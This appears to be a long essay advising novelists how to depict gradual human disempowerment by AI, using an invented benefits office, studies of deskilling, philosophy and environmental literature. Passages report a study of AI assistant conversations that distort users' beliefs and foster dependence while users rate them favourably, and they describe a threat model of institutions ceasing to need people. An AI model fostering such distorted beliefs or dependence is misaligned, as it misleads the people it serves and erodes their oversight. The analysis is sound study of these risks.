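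A further experiment used five real lakes and found an even larger gap, 6.71 against 7.76. The researchers had picked the lakes with the strongest trends from a database, so the result is weaker evidence about lakes in general. All the participants saw eighty years at a glance, in a study that took about two minutes, and nobody measured whether they did anything afterwards. Readers of a novel might take three hundred pages to go through the same eighty years, one winter at a time.

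*Informing the Boiling Frog* traces the idea to Lake Carnegie. Grace Liu, then a student at Princeton, learned that the lake had not frozen over for several winters in a row, and older residents told her how much they missed skating on it. The paper suggests other signs of the same kind, such as the disappearance of white Christmases. Skating on the lake and white Christmases are things that people looked forward to and that plainly either happened or didn't, so a novelist could use them without a graph.

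### Data centres and empty desks

The obvious pictures of AI are a windowless data centre and an office full of empty desks. They show that AI is present or that people are absent, but not that people have lost influence. A writer can test such a picture by asking whether it would look any different if people had kept their influence. The data centre fails this test because it looks the same from the road whether or not anyone can overrule the systems it runs. Much of what it does may also have nothing to do with AI, such as storing people's holiday photos.

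The benefits office ends up with thirty-eight empty desks, but they don't show whether claimants have lost influence. The desks would be just as empty if the council had kept its two best caseworkers and given them the power to reverse any decision, and claimants might then have more influence than before. Film-makers can sometimes show the loss in people's bodies, as in *WALL-E*, but relative disempowerment doesn't harm people's bodies. People might even be fitter because they have more time to exercise.

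Carson's method is more promising because it begins with something present. Early in the story, a caseworker comes to the counter with a claimant's file, listens to his sister, crosses out a figure and writes her initials beside the new one. The reader sees this happen several times, with different people. Years later, a clerk clearing out the archive notices that the files have no crossings-out after a certain date. Fewer corrections could mean fewer mistakes, so the reader also has to know about a mistake in one of the unmarked files. The missing initials then show that nobody corrected the decision when it needed correcting, which the empty desks could not show.

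The office also has a sign as attractive as Kingsolver's butterflies. A claimant sends in forty pages of medical records and gets a decision in ninety seconds. He is delighted and tells his neighbours. A reader who stops to think will see that no person could have read the records before the decision. But a person might still read them if he objected, so the writer also needs to show what happens when he does.

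### Wages and first jobs

Economic statistics come closer to the loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because they can show whether anyone still needs people's work. The most direct is labour's share of income, the part of a country's income that goes to people for working rather than to the owners of land, buildings, machines and software. This share can fall while everyone's pay rises, so it could reveal a relative loss that people wouldn't see in their own pay.

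Labour's share of income is a poor sign of AI's effects, though, because so many other things affect it. In the United States, it fell markedly in the 2000s, long before chatbots could have been the cause. Economists have blamed imports, weaker unions, the growing dominance of a few large firms and cheaper machinery. Part of the movement depends on how statisticians treat the self-employed. A plumber's income, for example, is partly pay for his work and partly a return on his van and tools. And a falling share need not mean that ordinary people are losing their hold on the economy, if they own much of the capital through their pensions. If a novelist puts a chart of the falling share on a minister's wall, readers may reasonably doubt that it shows AI disempowering people.

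Entry-level hiring makes a better scene because every reader can picture a graduate sending off applications and hearing nothing, but the cause of any slowdown is also in dispute. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, began raising interest rates in March 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Expensive borrowing makes firms cautious, and it is easier to stop hiring beginners than to dismiss existing staff. Technology firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic. If graduates had a harder time from 2023 onwards, either AI or these other pressures could explain it.

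Economists can try to separate the two by comparing young people in jobs that AI could largely do with young people in other jobs, or with older colleagues in the same job. A novel can make the same comparison with two sisters who leave college in the same summer, one trained as a paralegal and the other as a physiotherapist. If only the physiotherapist finds work, while the law firms keep all their experienced staff, the reader has a fair reason to suspect AI. The reader still can't be sure, because a fall in property sales could have reduced the law firms' work without affecting the clinics.

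Even if the cause of a fall in entry-level hiring were certain, the fall would not prove that people were losing influence. Unemployed graduates can still vote and march, and governments have often been afraid of them. The fall is an early sign that too few people will understand the work later. If the benefits office takes its last trainee in year 3, claimants will notice nothing at first, because plenty of experienced caseworkers remain. By year 10 those caseworkers will have left, and nobody will have learned the rules from them. An empty trainee's desk is therefore a reasonable sign of growing dependence, provided the reader knows what the trainee would have learned there.

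### The last appeal

The benefits office can have its own frozen lake in the appeals that officers hear. With invented figures for the years between the first and the eighth, the decline might look like this:

| Year | Appeals heard by a person each week | Did a person hear any appeal that year? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Yes |
| 3 | 36 | Yes |
| 5 | 22 | Yes |
| 7 | 8 | Yes |
| 8 | 0 | No |
| 10 | 0 | No |

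The last column is more useful to a writer than the middle one, which would make a dull chapter. A writer can build a scene around the first year in which no person hears an appeal. A claimant arrives at the hearing room with a letter from her doctor, as her father did in year 2, and finds that the room is now used to store boxes.

The Liu experiments support this choice only indirectly. Their lakes froze in some winters and not in others, and people mistook a gradual decline in freezes for a sudden change. The hearings stop once and never resume, so the procedure really does change suddenly. Readers could still make a similar mistake and conclude that the town lost its influence in year 8. The number had already fallen from 50 to 8 without anyone abolishing anything, but readers may look for a villain who abolished the hearings.

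A closer match would be something that happens only in some years. Perhaps a caseworker used to overrule the system just before Christmas so that a family in trouble got its money in time. This happened in most of the early years, then in one year out of three, and then never. Residents would remember the good years, as the people of Princeton remember the skating. Nobody could tell which year was the last until several Christmases later, and that uncertainty is truer to gradual disempowerment than the locked room is.

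The last appeal is informative because the difference between eight appeals and none changes what a claimant can do. In year 7, a claimant with a good case and some persistence can still reach a person who might change the decision, but in year 8 she cannot, however good her case is. A sign based on the first year with fewer than twenty appeals would give the story a date but would mark no such change. Lakes have a similar threshold, since people can skate on them only if they freeze.

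The hearing room might also be empty because the system makes so few mistakes that nobody wants to appeal. In that case the claimants have lost nothing, as long as they can reopen it. To rule this out, the writer has to show that somebody tried to appeal. One scene in which a claimant objects and gets only a second calculation is enough.

The opposite error is harder to spot, because hearings can continue after they have stopped affecting decisions. In year 7, officers might have heard eight appeals a week and changed nothing. A more accurate sign would then be the last year in which an appeal changed a decision. That year is harder for a novelist to use, because the room is still open and the officer still offers people tea, but it is also harder for the council to fake. The council can't stage the freezing of a lake, but it can avoid reporting a year without hearings by hearing one appeal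 every December and rejecting it.

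## Showing that a pleasant arrangement can be a loss

A reader may believe the whole story of the benefits office, up to the empty hearing room, and still ask what is so bad about it, because nine in ten claimants are satisfied. Climate novels don't have this problem, because their readers already know that a flood is bad.

The two kinds of story differ most sharply here. In relative disempowerment, the people affected would say that things have improved, and they would be right about the speed and the money. The writer has to give readers a reason to see a loss anyway, preferably without making the satisfied characters look stupid.

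Evidence can help with part of the case that a pleasant arrangement can be a loss, because researchers can check whether people approve of things that mislead them. Whether a contented person can lose something that matters is a philosophical question, and philosophers disagree about it.

### What users approve of

Sharma and colleagues, who defined situational disempowerment, looked for it in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. The researchers could seldom see what users valued or what users did afterwards, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, meaning signs that a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They compare this to the potential any doctor has to disempower patients because doctors control access to medicines and much of what patients know about their own illnesses,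 even though a good doctor doesn't disempower them.

One Claude model filtered out largely irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Someone who asks whether to send a message now but still makes the decision counts as mild, while someone who habitually asks what to do about things that matter counts as moderate.

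About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common of the three kinds of severe potential. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. The 8% is more useful to a novelist because it includes ordinary people asking, for example, whether they were wrong to shout at their sister.

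To measure approval, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential were rated thumbs up more often than average. This held for beliefs, value judgements and actions.

When the conversation showed that the harm had actually happened, approval depended on the kind of harm. Users who had taken on false beliefs still approved more than average, but approval fell well below average where users had acted against their values or adopted judgements that were not their own. These low ratings come partly from how the researchers found the cases. They often identified them by expressions of regret, such as a user saying of a message he had sent that "it wasn't me", and people who say they regret a conversation will naturally rate it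 badly. The low ratings are therefore not enough to conclude that people turn against an assistant once they have to live with the consequences.

The false beliefs are the better model for a story about contentment, because most of those users went on believing, and some thanked the assistant for opening their eyes. If a man sends a love letter the assistant wrote and winces at the reply, he has noticed his loss, and the writer doesn't have to argue that it is one. But he may never notice the loss if he breaks with his brother over a conspiracy that never existed and is grateful for the advice.

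These numbers have several limitations. They come from one product, whose users may differ from other people. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a less flattering answer. Those who click a thumb are also not a random sample. A model made the severity ratings, and in validation over 95% of them fell within one level of a human's. That is a weak test on a four-level scale, because a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". The figure therefore gives little assurance that the model can tell mild from moderate, and the 8% depends on that distinction.

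Two of the study's four authors work at Anthropic. The other two, Douglas and Duvenaud, had a different stake, since they had already argued in print that gradual disempowerment was a serious danger. Anthropic says that AI's influence in these personal matters is helpful in the vast majority of cases, and the study does not contradict this. In a post about opening its data to outsiders, Anthropic also concedes that analyses published by AI companies "often answer the lab's questions".

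Choosing answers that people like does not necessarily make an assistant more disempowering. Companies train assistants partly with preference models, which predict the answers people will like. Sharma and colleagues used one to choose among 32 candidate answers to each of 360 artificial prompts, and the share of disempowering answers did not change much. A story in which the assistant grows more flattering every year because users reward it is plausible, but this experiment does not support it.

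### Skills that nobody misses

A satisfied user may also be losing an ability, or failing to acquire one, without any sign of it in the results. Grace Liu, who ran the frozen-lake experiments, has since studied this with Christian and other colleagues in three randomised experiments on a total of 1,222 people (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 2026).

In the most careful of the three experiments, 667 recruits began with three easy fraction problems. Half of them then did eleven more with an AI assistant, which would give the right answer to anyone who typed "answer?". The others did the same eleven without it. Everyone then did three final problems without the assistant. The people who had used AI solved 71% of these, and the others solved 77%. The gap was larger in a reading test (76% against 89%). It was largest in an earlier fractions experiment (57%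 against 74%), but the researchers had excluded people who solved too few problems in that experiment, and weak participants with an assistant could pass that check by copying.

People who had AI were also more likely to skip problems afterwards in two of the three experiments. In the careful experiment, the difference was too small to rule out chance. Participants who said they had mainly asked for answers did worse at the end than those who asked for hints (65% against 76%). But they had chosen how to use the assistant, so some other difference between the groups may explain the gap.

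All this happened within 15 minutes, and the researchers don't know whether the effect would last until the next day. They also paid the same for right and wrong answers, so people who had just lost a helper may have been able to do the sums but not bothered to.

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software developers two tasks that required learning an unfamiliar programming library, and let half of them use AI. The AI group scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and was not significantly faster. Developers who asked the AI for explanations learned more than those who handed the work over, but that comparison is rough because only about 26 people used AI, in half a dozen different ways. Tamkin works at Anthropic and Shen did the research on an Anthropic fellowship, so the result ran against the company's interest.

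*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which the scores of people who used AI overestimated how well they would do without it. Similarly, a manager at the benefits office who judged a young caseworker by her results in year 3 would think her excellent, and could not tell from those results how well she would do without AI.

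The best-known evidence on experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, but it is weaker than its fame suggests. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the objections: the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, and detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly.

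Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, then followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found polyps of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it, a difference that chance could easily produce. The Polish and Norwegian studies counted different things, but a modest loss of skill would fit both. The Norwegian figures for experienced doctors are compatible with a range from a 24% fall in the odds of finding such a polyp to a 12% rise. The Polish figures, adjusted for other factors, are compatible with a fall of between 11% and 47% in the odds of finding an adenoma.

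Researchers haven't settled whether a veteran would lose her skill, so a trainee who never acquires it is a safer choice for a novelist. Either way, a lost skill only sometimes means a loss of power, as the example of the navigator with GPS shows. In the office, the skill matters because it affects whether the town could ever do without the system.

Some people do feel the loss. In his student essay *AI's Catastrophic Risk Isn't Rogue Machines, It's Cognitive Surrender*, Evan Liu (2026) writes that the speed at which AI produces code leaves him "feeling empty and mindless". He would make a good character, but readers would side with him because he is unhappy. It would be harder to show the loss in a classmate who finishes the same project in ten minutes and happily goes swimming.

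### Can a contented person lose anything?

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. They would float in a tank with electrodes in their brains, convinced they were making a friend or writing a great novel. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in, because we want to do things and not just feel as if we had done them. If he is right, more matters in a life than how it feels from the inside.

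The experience machine is a poor analogy for the benefits office, though, because the claimant's rent is real. Nozick's "result machine" fits better, since it produces in the real world whatever result a person would have produced. He still found it disturbing, because such machines would be living our lives for us. That objection is strong against an assistant that writes a man's love letters but much weaker against software that calculates a housing allowance, since hardly anyone regards that calculation as part of living their life. The objection might apply to the town as a whole if people think of governing themselves as something to do together and not just a service to receive.

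Some critics think that status quo bias, our tendency to prefer whatever we already have, explains why people refuse to plug in. Felipe De Brigard tested this in a 2010 paper by asking students to imagine that they had been in the machine all along and could now leave. When he told them nothing about the life outside, roughly half wanted to stay. If contact with reality mattered to them as much as Nozick supposed, far more should have chosen to leave.

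Status quo bias also works against the contented town. After ten years the system is the status quo, so residents would probably want to keep it even if they would not have chosen it at the start. A writer can show this by having someone ask the same family, in year 1 and again in year 10, whether a computer or a person should decide if Grandmother keeps her flat. The first time they laugh at the idea of a computer deciding, and the second time they laugh at the idea of a person doing it.

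Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) defines freedom as not being subject to another's power to interfere at will, so whether a person is free does not depend on how their situation feels. A slave whose kindly master never interferes is still unfree, because everything he enjoys depends on the master's continuing goodwill. In a later book, Pettit gives the example of Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, whose husband adores her and lets her do nearly anything she likes, but could forbid it at any time.

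The claimant in year 10 is like Nora because somebody could change the rules of the system without hearing from her. People in another's power often learn to please, which a writer can show. Claimants might swap tips at the bus stop about phrases that seem to help a claim, and a mother might correct her son's honest letter because it sounds ungrateful.

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer object that a person's freedom depends on how likely others are to interfere. If the master is certain never to interfere, they think the slave's dependence on him does little to reduce the slave's freedom. Writers about AI face a further difficulty, because Pettit thinks that only an agent can dominate someone, and the office may have no master. The council may be afraid to touch the system, and the supplier may only be following the contract. If the supplier's owner can cut off anyone he dislikes,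 Pettit's argument fully applies, but the story is then about a powerful man rather than about AI.

People can also stop wanting what they cannot have. Jon Elster named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The economist Amartya Sen argued that poor people with very little hope may learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so a survey of their satisfaction would hide how badly off they are. The 90% satisfaction in the benefits office could hide something similar.

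The claimant's contentment could also mean that the service is good. Anyone can dismiss another person's happiness as adaptation, but the charge is insulting and hard to disprove. Adapting is also often sensible, and a footballer with bad knees who comes to love coaching has not been fooled. The order of events helps to tell the cases apart. If the claimant wants a hearing, learns that there are none, and a month later says that hearings were always a waste of time, readers will suspect that she changed her mind because she couldn't have one. They have no reason to suspect this if she lost interest years before hearings ended.

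Even readers who think welfare consists of feeling good, or of getting what one wants, should worry about the next wrong decision. They can accept all of these stories and still deny that the claimant is worse off. But a family whose fire insurance has lapsed has lost something they would need in a fire, even if they are perfectly happy and nothing has burned. Kulveit and colleagues rely mainly on this kind of reasoning, because they fear what institutions that no longer need people might do. It doesn't depend on a particular theory of the good life, so it may be the best argument for a novelist who wants to reach sceptical readers, though the story has to show that the system can be wrong.

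The defenders of delegation also have a good case. We trust pilots and surgeons with our lives, and passengers would be foolish to insist on a say in how the plane is flown. Sharma and colleagues deny that deference is a problem in itself. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that a person has reason to accept an authority if following it, rather than her own judgement, helps her do better what she already has reason to do. He made an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. Most people would include marriage among these, but not the calculation of a housing allowance, so a writer who chooses the allowance has to find the loss in something other than the calculation.

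### Mond and the Savage

Aldous Huxley presented both sides of the argument in *Brave New World* (1932). His World State breeds and conditions people to enjoy the lives it assigns them, and supplies a drug, soma, for any unhappiness that remains. John, known as the Savage, grew up outside it on a reservation in New Mexico, reading Shakespeare. Towards the end of the novel, he argues with Mustapha Mond, one of the ten men who control the world.

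Mond is a formidable opponent because he knows what people have lost. He has read the forbidden books, and he gave up a career in physics to take the job. He admits that stability has deprived the world of great art, free science and religion, and he thinks the trade was worth it. When John's friend Helmholtz Watson says that an artist needs something to write about, Mond agrees. When he is asked why the state doesn't make everyone an Alpha, its cleverest caste, he describes an experiment in which 22,000 Alphas had Cyprus to themselves. Within six years they were fighting a civil war, and 19,000 of them died.

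John cannot refute this, and barely tries. He says he wants poetry, danger, freedom and sin. Mond replies that he is claiming the right to be unhappy, and John agrees. Mond then lists what comes with it, including old age, cancer, hunger and constant fear of what may happen tomorrow. After a long silence, John says, "I claim them all." Mond shrugs and tells him he's welcome to them.

The silence shows that John understands what his choice entails, so readers can disagree with him without thinking him naive. Huxley has also given them reason not to expect contented people to be grateful for rescue. Two chapters earlier, John throws a hospital's soma ration out of a window to free the workers, and they attack him.

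In a 1946 foreword, Huxley regretted offering the Savage only an insane life in Utopia or a primitive one on the reservation, when he could have added a sane community between them. A story about the benefits office could make the same mistake. If the only alternative to the system is a month's wait for the rent, most readers will rightly side with the system. But the town could have had fast decisions and kept a few officers with the power to reverse them. A character ought to propose this, so that readers can see what the council gave up for the last small saving.

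A writer about AI has a harder task than Huxley in another respect. The World State conditioned its citizens' tastes from before birth, which gives readers an excellent reason to distrust their happiness. Nobody conditioned the claimants, who like the service because it is fast and usually right. The story may also have no equivalent of Mond, since no one designed the whole arrangement or knows enough to defend it as he could. Its best defender may be a claimant who lost her flat while the old office's forty human staff looked for her file.

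### Three tests for a scene

Based on these arguments, a writer can ask of any scene of pleasant dependence whether the person can refuse, whether people can go back, and whether they would object if they understood.

Being able to refuse only matters if the person can get by after refusing. In year 2, a claimant who distrusts the computer can ask for a caseworker and still get her rent money. In year 10, she can still ask, but a friendly clerk will only offer to run the calculation again. She is free to withdraw her claim, but then she can't pay the landlord. The clerk should be kind, because if he is rude, readers will blame him and think that better manners would solve the problem.

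The story can show whether the town is able to go back by having someone try. In one scene, the council votes calmly to hear appeals again, and it has the money to do so. It advertises for officers, and pleasant, intelligent people apply, but none of them has ever decided a claim. The officer meant to train them started after the last trainee had left. She can tell them which button to press, but when one of them asks why a widow's allowance stops after a year, she looks it up in the system.

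Plenty of good arrangements fail both tests. A family in a city flat can't refuse mains water and couldn't go back to a well, but they know roughly how the water reaches them and would choose it again. So the writer also has to ask whether people would object if they understood the arrangement. This test is the easiest to rig, because a writer who wants an objection can always decide that anyone who doesn't object hasn't understood yet.

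One safeguard is to show two sensible claimants reacting differently to the same fact. Suppose the officer lets slip that she has signed every recommendation for two years without changing one. The first claimant is appalled, because he had pictured someone reading his letters. The second remembers waiting a month under the old office and says she'd rather get an answer from a machine than wait for a person. If readers can't respect the second claimant's view, the writer has made the test too easy.

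The first claimant can then ask whether she, though happy for the system to decide her own claim, is also happy to live in a town where no person could decide a claim. She may well say yes, and then the writer has found a reader's strongest reason for thinking that nothing is wrong. But she could also say no without contradicting herself, because she chose the quick answer for her own rent and nobody asked her about the town.

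## Choosing a witness and explaining the cause

The two claimants found out only because the officer accidentally told them that nobody changes the system's decisions. Most stories need someone who can notice the loss without such luck, and then an explanation of how it happened.

Environmental writers often find their witness among the people who live with the harm. Ken Saro-Wiwa belonged to the Ogoni people, whose land in the Niger Delta was polluted by oil companies, and Arundhati Roy travelled to the villages that the Narmada dams would flood. Saro-Wiwa and the villagers could describe what had happened or was about to happen to them. People who are gradually disempowered by AI may have no such harm to describe if their income still arrives on time.

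### Out of sight to whom?

Nixon defines slow violence partly as violence that happens out of sight. In *Slow violence and toxic geographies*, Davies (2019) asks who it is out of sight to. Between 2016 and 2018, Davies interviewed people in Freetown, a small Louisiana settlement that former slaves founded in 1872. Freetown lies in what some locals and activists call Cancer Alley, an 85-mile stretch of the Mississippi with 136 petrochemical plants and seven oil refineries.

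A woman Davies calls Daisy has lived there for seven decades, on land her family has owned since 1878. She told him that the grass doesn't get as green as it used to. Other residents had noticed that certain frogs and birds were gone and that garden plants sprouted in the wrong season. They showed him cracks around their door frames, which they blamed on pile-driving. Davies calls this "slow observation". He argues that people can learn about the harm because it is slow, which gives them decades to compare one spring with another. Davies, who had no earlier springs to compare, often couldn't see the changes himself.

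The residents are better witnesses to the changes than to their causes. Frogs can disappear for several reasons, and Davies acknowledges that the effects on health are contested. But he has shown that a resident can easily see a harm that the visiting professor interviewing her cannot.

Davies also disagrees with Nixon's view that such harm continues because it lacks arresting stories. He thinks that places like Freetown are full of them, but that "those stories do not count". In 2016, a law clinic told the state regulator that a proposed methanol plant would disproportionately affect Black residents, but the plant still got its permits.

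This is useful to a writer about AI because people can be heard without having influence. Officials could ignore Freetown because its residents had little money or political influence. Gradual disempowerment would put most people in that position, however well they told their stories. A scene can show an official who listens to a claimant for an hour, believes her, and has no reason to act.

### The narrator of *Animal's People*

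Indra Sinha's novel *Animal's People* (2007) has a narrator who resents being a witness. It is set in Khaufpur, an invented city modelled on Bhopal, where gas from a Union Carbide factory killed thousands of people in and after December 1984. The narrator is nineteen and calls himself Animal, because the poison bent his spine and he walks on all fours. Nixon (2009), in *Neoliberalism, Slow Violence, and the Environmental Picaresque*, admires the choice of a destitute outcast as narrator, whose perspective from the slum includes the distant company that harmed it. Everyone knows the company's name, but it stays out of reach of the courts.

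When a journalist asks for his story, Animal accuses reporters of turning his neighbours into storytellers, "but always the same story". He imagines the journalist's readers as thousands of eyes and wonders whether they have ever slept in a place like his. Rickel (2012) argues in *The Poor Remain* that Sinha is satirising books that let comfortable readers feel they have done some good by reading about suffering.

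Animal eventually talks into the journalist's tape recorder because he has the chance of an operation to straighten his spine, and he hopes that telling the story will help him decide whether to have it. A writer about AI can give a witness the same kind of personal reason to tell her story. A claimant who is deciding whether to move to a town that still has caseworkers will notice more than one who exists to warn the reader, and readers will enjoy spending time with her more.

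Animal's body is harder to replace. He can't remember walking upright and knows that he did only because people tell him so. A young claimant would also know her past only from others, but Animal can feel his spine. Pollution often gives people physical evidence of this kind, while being unable to appeal does not. *Introduction to Part II* (Davies and Mah, 2020) describes how pollution sticks in the throat, causes rashes and leaves people short of breath.

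The novel ends with Animal's warning that "Tomorrow there will be more of us". *The Postcolonial Picaro in Indra Sinha’s Animal’s People* (Bartosch, 2012) calls this a gloomy prophecy, and it is gloomy because readers have spent the whole book among the sick. The supplier of the benefits system could use the same sentence to advertise it, with a photograph of satisfied claimants.

### When AI helps to write the testimony

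Testimony works for drought because losing a well doesn't impair a farmer's judgement. Gradual AI disempowerment may impair the judgement of its witnesses. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to choose, interpret and personalise much of what people read and watch. AI already suggests phrases to people even when they do their own writing.

Culture also shapes what people want. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the modern Western view of individual freedom as central to a good life would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier societies. A person could therefore lose her influence and also stop thinking she ought to have any. Someone who has asked an assistant about everything since childhood might find an appeal hearing as strange and outdated as people today find a duel.

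*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical commentary on their paper, is less pessimistic. It argues that people will decide which culture succeeds as long as they have most of the money, because people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and others will copy those who are flourishing. This is a good reply when the harm is visible, as with a man who has given up his friends for an app. It is weaker when nobody does badly. A claimant who cannot appeal will learn nothing about appeals by comparing herself with her neighbours if they are all flourishing and cannot appeal either.

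So some witnesses may see clearly, but a writer can't assume that they will. Sinha's *Animal's People* offers a way to show this difficulty. It opens with a note by a fictional editor, who promises that the words are Animal's own, though somebody has transcribed them from tapes and translated them from Hindi. One reviewer found the tapes "an irritating framing device". Rickel thinks such readers want to believe that the witness is speaking to them directly, and that Sinha means to disturb that belief.

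In the benefits office, a claimant might write, "My back went in March and I can't lift my daughter." Her assistant turns this into a polite paragraph about a recent decline in mobility. The office's system files it as "Health: change reported." All three versions are true, and she approved the second because it sounded more educated than she did. A novelist can print them one after another and let the reader notice that the daughter is no longer mentioned.

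### Four possible witnesses

No one in the town sees everything, so the choice of witness depends on what the writer can afford to leave out.

| Witness | What they can know | What they cannot know |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced worker | How people used to make decisions, and which ones they could change | What has happened inside since she left |
| Outsider | How another place does it | What has changed here |
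| Older person who remembers | What it was like to live under both arrangements | How much her memory has improved the old one |
| Contented narrator | Why people like the new arrangement | What she is missing |

The displaced worker is one of the thirty-eight caseworkers who left. When a neighbour shows her his refusal letter, she sees that he ticked the wrong box, a mistake she would once have phoned him about. She hasn't decided a claim for six years, so she might be wrong about the current rules. Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher at the company Hugging Face, told CBS News that people lose skills they don't practise, and that there may then be no human who can fix the system when it goes wrong. Readers may also suspect the caseworker of bitterness, which a writer can prevent by giving her a job she much prefers, at a garden centre.

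Like Davies in Freetown, an outsider sees how things are but not how they have changed. An inspector from a town that still hears appeals might ask to see the hearing room and find it full of boxes. She would notice at once what the residents stopped noticing years ago, but she couldn't tell whether they had fought for the room or never used it. An outsider also has to come from somewhere different, and Kulveit and colleagues expect disempowerment to be global in the end, which would leave no such place. But the philosopher Petr Jedlička, in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, Europe and China because their institutions differ. If he is right, there could be outsiders for a long time.

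The older person is the witness most like Daisy. She remembers the caseworker who listened to her, crossed out a figure and wrote a better one beside it. She may have forgotten that she waited six weeks for that conversation, and readers who suspect nostalgia will stop trusting her. Daisy kept the deed to her family's land in a bedside drawer. The old woman could keep the council's letter from year 1, which raises her allowance, as she remembers, and apologises for the delay she may have forgotten.

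A contented narrator can best explain why the town doesn't object, since people often approve of conversations with AI that mislead them or foster their dependence. The difficulty is letting readers see more than she does. In Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day* (1989), the butler Stevens dismisses two Jewish maids on his employer's orders in the 1930s and presents it as a professional duty. Readers can judge him because they know what was happening to Jews in that decade. They don't have that kind of knowledge about the benefits office, so the narrator has to supply it by accident. She might tell a friend that the system is considerate because it recorded her husband's death and reduced her allowance before she had told anyone he had died.

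If the story has room for two witnesses, the contented claimant and the former caseworker make a good pair, because they are likely to be wrong in opposite directions. In one scene, the claimant could be chatting over the garden fence and tell the caseworker about her allowance. The caseworker goes quiet, then asks whether anyone rang her. The claimant says no, they never bother you, and later worries that she was tactless.

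### The hammer factory

None of these witnesses could say why it happened. The hammer factory example from CBS News is one of the clearest explanations of how people could bring about a result none of them wants, and some invented prices make it easier to follow. Suppose a hammer costs the owner $18 to make with human workers, and she sells it for $20. Her competitor buys robots, makes the same hammer for $9 and sells it for $14. If she keeps her price, her customers leave. If she matches his, she loses $4 on every hammer with human workers but makes $5 with robots.

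If she refused the robots out of loyalty to her workers, her competitor would take her customers, she would close, and the workers would still lose their jobs a year or two later. Knowing this makes it easier for her to buy the robots. Her competitor may have reasoned the same way and bought his because he expected her to buy first.

Kulveit and colleagues also expect firms that insist on close human oversight to lose out to firms that let AI make decisions. Once both factories have robots, the competitor might let an AI system change his prices every hour. The owner, who approves each of her own price changes, finds in the morning that she has lost the night's orders. She starts approving changes in batches, and after a while without reading them. Firms and workers may also stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, even before the machines can do the work. The factory could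 then stop taking apprentices while it still needs them.

The example depends on several assumptions, which a careful writer will know. The robots have to be cheaper and at least as good, and customers must not care who made their hammers. There must be no law requiring every factory to keep its workers, because that would free the owner from having to outdo her competitor (though perhaps not a foreign one). The dismissed workers must also have no better work to go to. After earlier inventions, many people eventually found other work, so CBS News asks readers to imagine that a human is never the best candidate for any job. Without this last assumption, the example shows only how people lose jobs making hammers.

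It also fits the benefits office badly, because no competitor can take the council's claimants away. The council feels pressure from its budget and from residents who ask why the next town spends half as much, but it could keep its caseworkers and survive. A novelist who gives the councillors the factory owner's excuse understates their responsibility.

### Tonnes, degrees and influence

Climate change has a similar cause. A factory owner who pays for a cleaner furnace may lose customers to one who doesn't, and most people who drive to work want to get to work, not to warm the planet. In both cases, harm comes from many people's sensible decisions. But emissions can be added up. A tonne of carbon dioxide has much the same effect on the climate whether it comes from a steelworks in Ohio or a car in Delhi, and the warming it causes is roughly proportional to the total:

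warming in °C ≈ 0.45 × carbon dioxide emitted, in trillions of tonnes

The United Nations' climate panel gives 0.45 as its central estimate, with a likely range of about 0.27 to 0.63. A factory that emits a million tonnes over its lifetime therefore adds a little less than half a millionth of a degree. This doesn't settle who is to blame, since the factory's customers wanted the steel. But a novelist can show a character the number, so that neither the character nor the reader can say his share of the warming was zero.

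Influence has no such unit. Suppose one company dismisses a hundred clerks who followed a manual, while another keeps all its staff but lets an AI system choose which towns get its next factories. Nobody can say which company has reduced human influence more, or add the two reductions together. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that there are few outside reference points for measuring such things. They suggest tracking several measures, including the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and the proportion of popular culture that people create. These would be useful, but one could rise while another fell, and there is no agreed way to combine them. Figures on how many call-centre workers AI has replaced, like those CBS News discusses, would count lost work but wouldn't show how much influence was lost with it.

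This makes it harder for a story to assign responsibility. At an inquiry into the benefits office, the supplier could say that it met its contract, the council leader could say that residents wanted lower taxes, and the claimants could say that they wanted their rent. Each could truthfully add that things would have gone much the same without them, and nobody would have a figure to show otherwise. The inquiry also could not say how much influence the town should have kept, whereas governments can at least agree to limit warming to two degrees and argue about how to do it.

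This point can be taken too far. Shread-Hewitt, in *Slow violence*, warns against treating slow violence as some "ethereal, inexplicable force", because people who do harm benefit when it seems to have no author. So even if nobody planned the town's loss, the story should say which councillor proposed closing the hearing room and who voted for it.

### The shell game

Readers will reasonably expect some other institution to step in. If AI takes people's wages, the government can tax the companies and share out the money. If the government becomes careless, voters can replace it, and newspapers can explain why they should. Kulveit has compared this kind of answer to a shell game, in which the pea is never under the cup the player lifts.

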